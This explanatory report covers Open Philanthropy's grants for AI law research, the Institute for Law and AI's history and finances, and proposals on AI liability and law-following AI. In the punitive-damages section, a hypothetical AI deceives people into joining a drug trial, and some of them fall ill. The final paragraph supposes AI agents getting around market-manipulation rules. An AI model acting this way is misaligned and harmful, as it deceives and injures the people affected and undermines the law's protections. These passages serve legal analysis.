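# Open Philanthropy's funding of AI law scholarship and the Institute for Law and AI

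## Who are the funder and the institute, and how did the institute come to work only on AI?

Open Philanthropy, a US grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, has funded legal research on advanced artificial intelligence since 2017. Such research covers who should pay when an AI system does harm, what powers regulators already have over AI companies, and whether the law could bind AI systems themselves. Open Philanthropy has given grants to law schools, individual professors and the Legal Priorities Project (LPP), a research group that began at Harvard and later became the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI). LawAI works only on AI law. Its initial funding came from another donor, and Open Philanthropy has published only a few small grants to it.

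### Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017).

Open Philanthropy's staff find and investigate promising recipients and advise a donor, and a separate legal entity then awards the money. Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, a page from before the change of name, lists the usual payers: Good Ventures, donor-advised funds (accounts at a charity from which a donor directs gifts), and two of Open Philanthropy's own affiliates. Good Ventures has no employees and relies on Open Philanthropy's staff for its research. The two are also closely connected through their leadership. Tuna chairs both of the funder's governing boards and Moskovitz sits on both, according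 to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. In most cases, then, an "Open Philanthropy grant" is money that Tuna and Moskovitz gave on the advice of Open Philanthropy's staff.

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. Coefficient Giving (2025) attributed the change to the growing share of its work for other donors, and turned its former programmes into funds that several donors can join. Alexander Berger reported that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures (Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*), so roughly four-fifths of the money still came from Good Ventures.

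Coefficient Giving compares whole causes before it looks at any single charity. It judges each cause by its importance (how many individuals the problem affects and how deeply), its neglectedness (how little money the problem already attracts) and its tractability (how far more money would help). The founders of LPP applied much the same tests to legal scholarship.

### How the Legal Priorities Project began

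Accounts of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) give three different years for its beginning, because they date different events. The idea came up in the autumn of 2018, in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their time and money. According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the institute's description of itself, the founders met at Harvard Law School and launched LPP in 2019. LPP introduced itself publicly on 30 August 2020, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. By then the group had registered as a nonprofit, held a seminar at Harvard Law School and run its first summer fellowship. The reference entry on the institute, EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI*, gives 2020 as the founding year.

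Christoph Winter led the project. He taught law at ITAM, a university in Mexico, and was also affiliated with Harvard. The launch post lists three other members of the founding team: Cullen O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI and with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation; Eric Martínez, who was at MIT; and Jonas Schuett, now Jonas Freund, who was at Goethe University Frankfurt. LawAI now credits Winter and Martínez with launching LPP, and O'Keefe and Freund with helping them.

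The institute's first money came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, who gave in two rounds on the advice of Effective Giving, a donor advisory organisation. The institute and Open Philanthropy both came out of effective altruism and thought in terms of ranked causes. They shared this outlook before any financial tie between them that the launch post reports.

### The 2021 research agenda

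In January 2021 LPP published *Legal Priorities Research* (Winter, Schuett and colleagues, 2021), a ten-author document meant to define its field. *Legal Priorities Research* argued that legal scholars should choose their subjects by importance, and that almost nobody was working out which subjects were important. It proposed "meta-level" research to determine which problems legal scholars ought to study, followed by "object-level" research on those problems.

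Most academics would agree that they should work on something important, but it is harder to decide how to measure importance. LPP based its measure on longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Longtermists usually argue that people who will live later count morally as much as people alive now, that there may be vastly more of them, and that some of what we do now could affect how well they live, or whether they live at all. They conclude that small changes in the prospects of the distant future may matter more than large changes in the present. They therefore worry especially about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future, because such a loss would affect everyone who might have lived afterward.

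A legal scholar can accept the call to prioritise but reject this measure. Someone who gives more weight to people now alive might rank prison conditions or access to courts far above synthetic biology and still be doing legal priorities research. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Christoph Winter on the Legal Priorities Project* (October 2021), Winter said that legal scholarship should rank its possible questions from first principles and evidence, and that LPP itself focused on future generations.

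Longtermism led Winter and colleagues to four focus areas:

- artificial intelligence;
- synthetic biology, where the worry is engineered pathogens;
- institutional design, or how to build governments and other bodies that decide well;
- meta-research, the study of how to set priorities in the first place.

They kept space governance and animal law for later. On their list, meta-research replaced extreme climate change, which had been one of the four areas the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) announced in August 2020. LPP added a chapter on climate in 2022. When a reader of the launch post asked about nuclear war, LPP replied that it was considering the subject but looked for areas that were relevant, neglected and tractable, and that nuclear security might be less neglected than others. AI came first on both lists, but each included several other subjects.

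### The turn to AI

Much of the early work of the Legal Priorities Project (LPP) concerned future generations in general. Martínez and Winter surveyed legal academics around the world on protecting people not yet born, and compared attitudes to such protection across cultures. LPP began to change direction in 2022, when it hired Matthijs Maas as a senior research fellow in law and AI. It explained the change in its annual report for 2022, posted on 2 May 2023.

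LPP's explanation was largely that forecasts of when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that would change society about as deeply as the industrial revolution did, had moved much closer. LPP conceded in a footnote that it had not anticipated this two and a half years earlier. A law review article can take a year or more to appear, and a new academic doctrine may need decades to reach the courts, so neither is much use against a danger that could be a few years off.

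Policymakers and legal academics had also begun to take AI seriously after the release of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and GPT-4. LPP expected some of them to worry about misalignment, the possibility that AI systems pursue aims their makers did not intend, and thought they might welcome help in regulating against it. It expected others to see how powerful AI was but ignore misalignment, in which case lawyers would have to head off harmful policies before they became hard to change. LPP also thought that people working on AI risk had come closer to agreeing on useful measures, such as safety evaluations of models and controls on computing power, so lawyers could now work on the details.

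Legal Priorities Project (LPP) staff also gave two reasons for moving away from the old subject. The first reason was that legal academics and policymakers had become less receptive to openly longtermist work since the November 2022 collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was among the best-known donors to longtermist causes. FTX's philanthropic arm, the Future Fund, had by July 2022 become the largest of the three funders that the EA Forum entry listed for LPP. The second reason was that LPP believed it had already made much of its case that legal protection for future generations is common sense, so further papers on the theme would add little.

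LPP therefore decided to start no new major projects on the general protection of future generations. It would write more reports and primers for decision-makers, because these take less time than journal articles and can answer a particular question. It would also give more weight to US law, because it thought that if transformative AI came soon, an American company would probably build it. LPP named some parts of US law that could decide whether an AI regulation survives in court, including Section 230, the statute that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post; the First Amendment, which might protect some of what AI companies do as speech; and the major questions doctrine, under which a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic or political weight.

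LPP wrote this account partly to raise money. The report closes with an appeal for donations, and LPP kept a longer version for major donors. It therefore had good reason to present its change of subject as strategy. But LPP also told donors from the effective altruism movement that one of the movement's central ideas had become a handicap with lawyers. That must have been uncomfortable to admit, which makes the account more believable. The funders' influence is harder to judge. LPP said that it had relied mainly on large grantmakers within effective altruism, some of which had recently cut back, but it did not list their preferences among its reasons for the change.

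In May 2023, LPP was still finishing a report on legal strategies against biological catastrophes, and it planned to focus more, but not exclusively, on AI. It narrowed its work to AI alone when it renamed itself LawAI. LawAI now says that its founders, after working on subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time and saw a lack of rigorous legal research on it. Its explanation no longer mentions longtermism or FTX.

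### When the name changed

LawAI's history of itself doesn't date the renaming, but other documents narrow it down. In September 2023 the group published *International AI institutions*, a survey of possible international bodies for AI, under its old name, the Legal Priorities Project (LPP). On 28 November 2023 Maas announced three further reports with a link to LPP's old website. *Advanced AI governance* (Maas 2023), a report from that month, now has the new name on its cover, but LawAI could have rebranded the file afterwards. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Maas 2024), the slides for a conference talk on 27 April 2024, gives an email address at LawAI. The renaming therefore most likely happened in the five months between the November announcement and the talk. The charity's registered name is still Legal Priorities Inc., which is useful for finding it in tax records.

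### LawAI in 2026

The mission changed along with the name. In its 2022 report, LPP described its purpose as research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* describes its purpose as legal analysis that serves security, welfare and the rule of law as AI spreads. Legislators of almost any party could endorse the newer wording, and LawAI stresses that it works across party lines. It still works on topics that reflect the older concerns, including the systemic risks of the most advanced models and government readiness for national security crises that involve AI.

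Three teams do the research. The US Law and Policy team, led by Mackenzie Arnold, studies regulators' powers and procedures, liability and insurance, and "compute", the specialised hardware that advanced models need. Lawyers are interested in compute because few companies supply it and regulators can detect it, measure it and deny access to it more easily than data or algorithms. The team also drafts model legislation and briefs legislative staff.

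The EU Law team concentrates on the part of the European Union's AI Act that governs general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and on how the authorities will enforce it. Emily Gillett leads the team as interim director. Winter personally advised the European AI Office, which oversees these models, on the safety and security chapter of its code of practice, a voluntary guide to compliance published in July 2025. This is a considerable commitment to European law for a group whose reasoning in 2023 favoured American law. The most likely explanation is that the Act, which came into force in August 2024, gave lawyers a detailed text to interpret while much of the American debate was still about whether to legislate.

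O'Keefe, who left OpenAI to become LawAI's director of research, heads the third team, Legal Frontiers. Its members develop legal ideas for problems they expect further AI progress to cause. Their main project is law-following AI, the proposal that designers should build AI agents to refuse illegal actions and that the law should require this in some settings. More recently, they have studied how governments and the companies they regulate could use AI to automate tasks such as checking compliance.

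LPP had the equivalent of 6.7 full-time staff at the start of 2023. LawAI grew from 20 to 28 people during 2025 and expected to grow by half in 2026. Its main offices are in Washington and in Cambridge, England. Winter is still the director and is now also an assistant professor of law and AI at the University of Cambridge. Three of the four founders, Winter, Martínez and Freund, sit on the board with Robert Trager of Oxford. LawAI extends its reach in legal academia beyond its own staff through visiting fellows and research affiliates who teach at other law schools, including Peter Salib, Alan Rozenshtein, Gabriel Weil, Yonathan Arbel and Noam Kolt.

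## Which AI law grants has Open Philanthropy published, and who pays for LawAI?

Open Philanthropy's published grants for legal work on AI total about $5.4 million between 2017 and 2025. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP), which later became LawAI, received $279,000 of this, or about 5%, all in 2023. LawAI has since grown with much larger sums from other sources. The largest, almost $5 million in 2024, came through National Philanthropic Trust, a charity that runs donor-advised funds, and tax filings do not show whose money it was.

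### The published grants

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Fellows, research and meetings on AI governance |
| February 2023 | LPP | $34,000 | Research on litigation in South Asia |
| February 2023 | University of Pavia | about $23,245 | A course on law, ethics and AI |
| June 2023 | LPP | $170,000 | General support |
| August 2023 | LPP | $75,000 | Summer fellowship in law and AI |
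| About 2024 | Touro College & University System | $19,783 | Gabriel Weil's research on AI governance |
| October 2024 | Vista Institute for AI Policy | $846,265 | Operating costs and field building |
| June 2025 | Hebrew University | about $2.7 million | Noam Kolt's lab |

Hebrew University received half of the total, and together with UCLA and the Vista Institute it received 94%. Open Philanthropy has given Kolt's university lab roughly ten times as much as it has publicly given LawAI, where Kolt is also a research affiliate. All three grants to LawAI date from before it adopted that name, and no grant under the new name is known.

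The true total could be higher because Open Philanthropy has no grant category for law. It files grants under headings such as "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", and its list has more than 2,600 entries, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that copies the list. A grant to a general research organisation might also pay a lawyer's salary without mentioning law.

### What the money was for

Open Philanthropy usually describes a grant in two or three sentences and rarely explains why it chose one recipient over another. The two largest grants went to universities, but only the older one is old enough to show what Open Philanthropy wanted at the start. According to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law*, professors Edward Parson and Richard Re planned to use the money for two research fellows, who would write academic papers and run workshops over three years. The grant averages about $512,000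 a year. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, investigated it.

Open Philanthropy gave LPP $170,000 as general support, which a recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Open Philanthropy described LPP's mission as legal research to reduce existential risks from AI and biological threats, so the grant was not purely for AI law. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project* dates the grant to June 2023.

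Open Philanthropy's $34,000 grant had even less to do with AI. It was for research on lawsuits in South Asia that could advance animal rights, pandemic prevention or AI safety. The Legal Priorities Project (LPP) may not have spent the money on its own staff. Its 2022 annual report mentions Kaustubh Chaturvedi, who had come to the field through LPP and was by then an "Open Philanthropy grantee" studying litigation strategies in South and Southeast Asia. The subject and timing match the grant, so LPP was probably hosting Chaturvedi's project.

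The $75,000 fellowship is therefore the only grant to LPP for AI law alone. Open Philanthropy paid for participants to work with LPP's researchers on legal questions about the risks of advanced AI.

The smallest grants supported individual professors. Open Philanthropy funded Weil's legal research through Touro, and Federico Faroldi received €22,000 through the University of Pavia to develop a course called "Law, Ethics, and AI: Alignment and Normative Risk". Faroldi's grant came from an open call for new university courses, according to Longterm Wiki's *University of Pavia*. Open Philanthropy also helped to pay for the running costs and programmes of an organisation, the Vista Institute, which works to build up AI law and policy as an academic field.

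### Law in the call for proposals

Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, has also invited lawyers to apply for money directly. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance included law as one of six subject areas, alongside technical governance, government policy, AI company policies, international governance and strategic analysis. Coefficient Giving asked for work on liability and antitrust, legal tools that could put broad policy ideas into effect, and the drafting of AI laws.

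Applicants had to show that their work could help with catastrophic risks from AI. Coefficient Giving said that knowing its general outlook would probably help applicants, but it expected many strong applicants to disagree with most of its AI staff.

The call favoured larger projects than most of those in the table. Coefficient Giving typically preferred to start new grantees on $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years. The grants to LPP, Pavia and Touro would all fall below this range. Coefficient Giving thought other funders should ideally support smaller projects, but applicants those funders had rejected could still apply. It also set a higher bar for general support than for a defined project, because everything an organisation might do is harder to judge than one piece of work.

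Coefficient Giving said that Good Ventures or any of more than 20 other philanthropists might fund a successful applicant. It let applicants choose whether to share their materials with the other philanthropists. It closed the call on 25 January 2026, saying that its staff would spend more time looking for neglected work themselves. It still expected its total giving to AI governance to grow that year.

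### LPP's early donors

After Ben Delo's initial gifts, LPP's next large donor was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who gave $265,000 in general support. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the gift among the fund's recommendations to Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that the fund, part of the grantmaker EA Funds, gave LPP another $135,000 to hire staff. Together, the two grants equalled more than half of LPP's 2021 revenue.

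The FTX Future Fund, which launched in February 2022, had committed nearly $1.2 million to LPP by that July, according to the EA Forum entry. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the Future Fund's staff resigned the same day, warning that they probably could not honour their promises. According to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023), some university researchers never received money they had counted on, while others tried to return grants before a court could order them to.

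It is unclear how badly this hurt LPP. LPP took in $1,458,617 in 2022, so the Future Fund's grants would have made up about four-fifths of the year's income if all the money had arrived by December. But LPP did not break down its income by donor in its public report. It said only that it had applied for 14 grants since late 2019, and that funders had approved ten in full and three in part, with one pending. LPP told supporters that it wanted to avoid depending on one or a few donors, but that this was difficult for a group that deliberately chose neglected subjects.

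### LawAI's finances since 2020

American charities report their finances to the tax authorities each year on Form 990. LawAI files under its registered name, Legal Priorities Inc, and ProPublica's *Legal Priorities Inc* gives these figures:

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $156,499 | $50,388 | $106,111 |
| 2021 | $750,428 | $439,049 | $413,824 |
| 2022 | $1,458,617 | $1,144,643 | $727,798 |
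| 2023 | $963,314 | $1,116,668 | $225,945 |
| 2024 | $7,852,814 | $2,055,293 | $6,023,466 |

By the end of 2023, LPP had only enough left to cover about ten weeks of spending. Its net assets fell by about $502,000 that year, almost $350,000 more than its deficit of $153,354. The difference could come from a grant that LPP had booked in an earlier year and then repaid or never received, or from an ordinary correction to its accounts, but the summary figures don't show the cause.

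Open Philanthropy made all three of its grants to LPP in this lean year. They equalled 32% of the $870,664 that LPP received in contributions in 2023, or 23% without the fellowship grant, which may have been paid in 2024. Open Philanthropy was therefore a more important donor to LPP then than its 5% share of the grants table suggests.

LawAI's revenue then rose eightfold in 2024. It spent about a quarter of that money that year and kept the rest, which was sensible if donors meant their gifts to last. In 2025 LawAI spent $5.1 million, about 71% of it on staff, so the 2024 surplus could have covered the whole year. The surplus will not last much longer at this pace. LawAI plans to increase its staff by half in each of the next two years, and if its spending grows at the same rate, it will need more than $11 million in 2027.

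Almost all of this money is donated. In 2024 LawAI earned $151,273 from services, about 2% of its revenue. In its report for 2025, LawAI thanks foundations, individual donors and many smaller contributors without naming them.

### Why the largest donor is unknown

Other charities' tax filings identify some of LawAI's donors. According to Grantable's *Legal Priorities Inc*, a summary of those filings, National Philanthropic Trust gave LawAI $4,974,689 in 2024, about 65% of the contributions LawAI reported for the year. The amount is at least consistent with LawAI's own return, and LawAI can't have booked it in 2023, when its total contributions were less than $900,000.

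A donor who opens a donor-advised fund at National Philanthropic Trust gives money to the trust, can claim a tax deduction immediately, and can wait years before recommending a charity to receive the money. The money legally belongs to the trust, so when the trust sends it on, its tax return lists the trust as the giver and the charity as the recipient, without linking the payment to a particular account. LawAI's return doesn't identify the donor either, because the public version of a charity's filing omits the names of its large contributors, and the contributor here would be the trust anyway.

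Grantable lists the gift's purpose only as "INTERNATIONAL", apparently a broad category that the trust applied to the payment. LawAI may well know who the donor is, but the donor could have asked the trust to keep their name private.

One small payment shows how money linked to Open Philanthropy can move this way. Grantable records a $34,000 gift from National Philanthropic Trust to LPP in 2023, the same amount as Open Philanthropy's grant for litigation research. Good Ventures' *Legal Priorities Project* lists that grant as awarded in February 2023. The three entries almost certainly describe one payment, which a donor-advised fund at the trust made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

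The trust holds accounts for many unrelated donors, so the $5 million may not have come from the same account. The match shows only that a payment in the trust's name could have come from Open Philanthropy. Without more evidence, outsiders can't tell whether Open Philanthropy had any part in the larger gift.

This uncertainty matters because the gift is large. LawAI and its predecessor received about $10.9 million in contributions from 2020 to 2024. The trust's single payment in 2024 equals about 45% of that, while Open Philanthropy's published grants equal less than 3%.

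Grantable's other entries for 2024 are $245,000 from Vanguard Charitable, which also runs donor-advised funds; $75,000 from Good Ventures for the summer fellowship; and $15,000 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, for research on global institutions. About $2.4 million of LawAI's contributions for the year remains unexplained. Some of it may have come directly from individuals, who don't file Form 990. The summary also omits at least one institutional gift, Open Philanthropy's $170,000 grant.

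### Other backers

Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has recommended LawAI and given it money. In *Institute for Law & AI (LawAI)*, it argues for donating because lawmakers need specialist help to write clear AI rules that can survive a court challenge. It also points to former LawAI trainees who now hold influential policy jobs, and thinks LawAI could use considerably more money to hire researchers and operations staff. Founders Pledge's *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* confirms that LawAI has received a grant but gives no amount in its description.

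LawAI has also done paid work for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government agency that funds scientific research. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists a nine-month contract worth £34,272, awarded on 24 April 2025 after a competition. LawAI was to provide research services for Safeguarded AI, a programme on making AI systems demonstrably safe. The contract is worth less than 1% of LawAI's spending that year, and it counts as earned income rather than a donation because ARIA was buying services.

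### What a grants list can miss

Open Philanthropy reported a total of $753,162 for the career plans of people who had lost support when the FTX Future Fund collapsed. The entry doesn't name the recipients, so the table above may be missing grants to lawyers working on AI.

Funders may also omit grants from their published lists or refer them to other funders. In its report on grants from the second half of 2021, the Long-Term Future Fund disclosed that two recipients had asked it not to publish reports on their grants, and that it had referred two more grants, worth $110,000 together, to private funders. Founders Pledge warns that its list is incomplete, partly for confidentiality. Coefficient Giving also advises donors other than Good Ventures, and its advice could bring LawAI money that appears under those donors' names or under no name.

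Adding several lists together can count the same grant more than once. The $34,000 for litigation research appears in the records of Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures and National Philanthropic Trust, so it could be counted three times. Grantable's summary lists the Long-Term Future Fund's $135,000 as a gift from Effective Ventures Foundation USA.

Coefficient Giving's list may not include all of Dustin Moskovitz's giving. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Moskovitz, along with Tallinn, as a source of money for some grants in its 2026 round. Anyone adding up Moskovitz's giving to AI law would therefore have to check that fund's list as well.

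## What do the funded scholars argue?

Most of this scholarship starts from the worry that courts act only after an accident, and that an AI accident could be too large for them to remedy. Gabriel Weil would make AI developers pay for risking a catastrophe, before one happens. Cullen O'Keefe, Christoph Winter and their co-authors want AI agents that refuse to break the law. Weil appears by name in Open Philanthropy's published grants, as does Noam Kolt, who also studies how AI systems could follow the law. No published grant mentions law-following AI or LawAI's papers on regulation and treaties, so for that work the record shows, at most, support for LawAI as an institution.

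### Why Weil wants strict liability

Weil teaches law at Touro University and worked mainly on climate policy before AI. He recalled on the AXRP podcast that he developed the liability proposal around a 2023 summer fellowship where he was the only lawyer (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). Open Philanthropy's small grant to Touro supported his AI governance research in general. The main paper, *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024), was in draft by 13 January 2024. The grant dates from about the same year, so it may have paid for the draft or only for later work.

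Weil sees AI risk as an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. On the AXRP podcast, he imagined a company with a 50% chance of making $100 billion, for an expected gain of $50 billion, and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. US agencies value a life at roughly $10 million, so a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected cost of about $80 billion. The company therefore has reason to take a gamble that is bad for everyone else, even without counting future generations.

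Ordinary accident law would do little to change the company's mind. In most cases a victim must prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, which usually means identifying a precaution that would have prevented the injury. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI reliably safe, so there may be none to identify. Weil also thinks courts would seldom treat the decision to release a system as negligent in itself. After a car crash, for example, jurors consider whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth making. Claims over badly designed products face a similar difficulty, because the victim generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed.

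Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues for strict liability, under which the victim doesn't have to prove fault. It compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. The law classes these activities as abnormally dangerous and makes people pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were. Judges could add the training and release of unpredictable AI systems to that class without new legislation. Weil considers this a modest extension of the doctrine, but doesn't expect judges to make it unless someone persuades them that advanced AI is dangerous.

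### How a small accident would pay for a large risk

Strict liability still doesn't work for the largest harms. A company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it has compensated their families, and after human extinction there is no one to sue. Insurance doesn't cover the shortfall because policies, as Weil understands it, tend to stop at around $10 billion.

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages, which come on top of compensation, after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug, can't find enough volunteers honestly, and deceives people into taking part. Some of them fall ill and sue. The company can pay for their injuries, but the case has also revealed that it released a system that would deceive people, without good reason to believe the deception would stop at one drug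 trial.

*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (Weil, 2024) gives a formula for each victim's share of the punitive damages:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, given what the company knew or should have known when it trained or released the system. CP is the victim's own loss, and CT is all the compensable harm the company could expect the system to cause. EP measures how much precautions against this kind of accident would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all the compensable harm.

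In a hypothetical example, a company releases a system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm from the catastrophe, N, is $1 billion. The company also expects the system to cause $100 million of ordinary harm. If all accidents were equally relevant to the catastrophe, someone who lost $1 million, a hundredth of the ordinary harm, would receive a hundredth of N, or $10 million, in punitive damages, plus $1 million in compensation.

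Now suppose that half the ordinary harm comes from deception and half from simple mistakes, such as misread invoices. Suppose also that precautions against deception do three times as much to prevent the catastrophe as precautions against mistakes. The last term of the formula is then 1.5 for deception and 0.5 for mistakes. For a $1 million loss, a victim of deception would receive $15 million in punitive damages and a victim of a mistake would receive $5 million. Punitive damages across all victims would still total $1 billion.

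The company can't shrink this bill by having fewer small accidents. If it halves the ordinary harm but leaves the catastrophe equally likely, each remaining victim receives twice as much. Halving the chance of catastrophe, however, would save it $500 million. The formula stops working only if the company eliminates small accidents altogether, because then there are no victims to sue.

### Objections to Weil's plan

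The most serious weakness in Weil's plan is that a system might cause no harm until it causes a catastrophe, or a company might learn to prevent small, embarrassing failures without fixing the dangerous ones. Weil admits both possibilities, but replies that the threat of liability can work as long as companies expect smaller accidents, even if none happen. That doesn't help if developers have good reason to think such accidents are unlikely. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil told a worried reader that the plan would work poorly in that case, and that it was unclear whether any politically viable policy would do much better.

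American courts are another obstacle. They award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil's figures give each of 100 trial participants $100,000 in compensation and $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times as much. On the AXRP podcast, he pointed out that judges had not followed two much more prominent scholars, Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, who made a related argument about punitive damages decades ago.

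Weil therefore relies mainly on legislatures. A statute could drop the recklessness requirement and warn companies in advance, which might also ease the constitutional problem. It could also allow damages for what a victim's life was worth to the victim, which almost no state now allows in a lawsuit over a death. On a strictly literal reading of current law, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero. Weil concedes that American legislatures almost never make it easier to sue, but he hopes that in a future political crisis over AI, making companies pay for the harm they cause will seem mild compared with a ban.

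Jurors would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Weil answers that regulators must make the same estimate before anything has gone wrong. In his view, jurors don't need to be accurate as long as they don't consistently guess too high or too low. Companies would then still expect to pay damages that roughly match the risks they create. This is a fair reply about incentives, but it may not satisfy a judge who has to defend one very large award on appeal.

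The plan also depends on insurers. Weil wants legislators to require liability insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities, partly because an insurer is likely to be more cautious than a developer who dismisses the risk. If a company can't find a policy it can afford, and investors won't put up the money instead, it can't release the model. Weil considers this the right result, though a critic could see it as a ban imposed by the insurance market. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) treat the availability of insurance as key to deciding how much liability is reasonable, and they would apply different rules to different kinds of AI harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) told a California working group that insurance probably won't work unless companies also face liability.

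### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

The most detailed reply to Weil comes from Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale, who co-wrote the paper on law-following AI. In 2024 he and two colleagues called accident law a stopgap until proper regulation arrived. His *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defends negligence at length. He argues that negligence law can reach the decision to release a system. A Pennsylvania court held in 2014 that a drug company can breach its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason to treat AI more leniently. When a model does something close to a crime, such as stealing, he would let the jury infer negligence without further proof.

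Ramakrishnan also argues that strict liability can make a company less careful when a disaster would bankrupt it. Suppose a developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but the disaster would cost $1 trillion under the cautious release and $5 trillion under the more profitable one. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it has a financial incentive to choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, the cautious release gives it a better chance of persuading a jury that it took reasonable care, and so of avoiding bankruptcy.

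This argument is strong against strict liability alone but weaker against Weil's full plan, which includes punitive damages after a near miss. The expected harm is $10 billion for the cautious release and $50 billion for the other, and the punitive damages would charge the company for the difference. This works only if a near miss happens and the company has $50 billion to pay.

Another of Ramakrishnan's objections applies to almost any kind of liability. A company that tests its models for dangers also creates evidence that plaintiffs can use against it, so the fear of lawsuits may discourage testing. He concludes that government or neutral experts must check developers' work before harm occurs. Weil would allow some safety rules too, as long as they don't displace lawsuits, but he wants liability at the centre. In the 2024 essay he argues that a regulator has to know both how large a risk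 is and what to do about it, while liability leaves the second problem to the companies, which know their systems best. He adds that liability rewards companies for discovering new safety measures, which fixed rules can't do. He returned to the theme in a 2025 paper, *Instrument Choice in AI Governance: Liability as the Indispensable Core*.

Others would instead limit developers' liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who obtain a safety certificate from a government-authorised private body be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse.

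### Law-following AI

Liability does little to restrain governments, which can often refuse to be sued and whose officials don't pay the damages. Weil wrote in *The limits of liability* (2024) that something like law-following AI would probably be necessary to control how governments use AI. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter set out the proposal for law-following AI in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. No published Open Philanthropy grant supported that article, and the nearest are the 2023 grants to the Legal Priorities Project.

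The proposal draws on agency law, which governs people who act for others. An accountant whose employer orders her to falsify the books still has a duty to obey the law and may go to prison if she complies, so the employer needs a willing accomplice. An AI agent that carried out every order would remove that check. Punishing the employer afterwards would still work in many cases, but not when investigators can't trace the order, when the employer can't pay, or when the employer is a government immune from suit. O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to their users only within the law, above all in high-stakes settings such as government.

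The scholars would place legal duties on the AI agent itself. It could have these duties without all the rights of a person, just as companies have many of the duties of people but cannot vote. The law could treat an agent's act as a violation without letting the agent own property or bring a lawsuit. Fines and prison would have little effect on an agent, so the practical burden would fall on the people who build and deploy it. They might have to show that it reliably refuses illegal orders before a public agency could use it.

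O'Keefe and colleagues emphasise obedience to the core of criminal and constitutional law, and would not require the agents to follow every law equally strictly. This is sensible, since people constantly break minor rules and an agent that never did might be of little use.

### Vague laws, unjust laws and false obedience

Older proposals for law-abiding machines required programmers to translate statutes into code, which is unworkable for a word like "reasonable". Current models can read the law as lawyers do, but they still need a way to handle unclear cases. An agent that refused to act in every such case would be nearly useless in business, where much of the law is unclear.

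Kolt is the lead author of *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), which proposes that AI designers borrow from the law's methods of interpretation as well as its rules. Open Philanthropy gave Hebrew University a grant for Kolt's lab about seven months before the paper came out, so the money may well have supported this research. The paper acknowledges that many crimes depend on intent, a concept that lawyers can't straightforwardly apply to software. It adds that some conduct is harmless when one person does it but harmful when a vast number of fast AI agents do it. Such agents might learn to get around rules against market manipulation that legislators wrote with human traders in mind. An agent could then obey the law perfectly and still do serious damage, and the paper accepts that the law itself may have to change.

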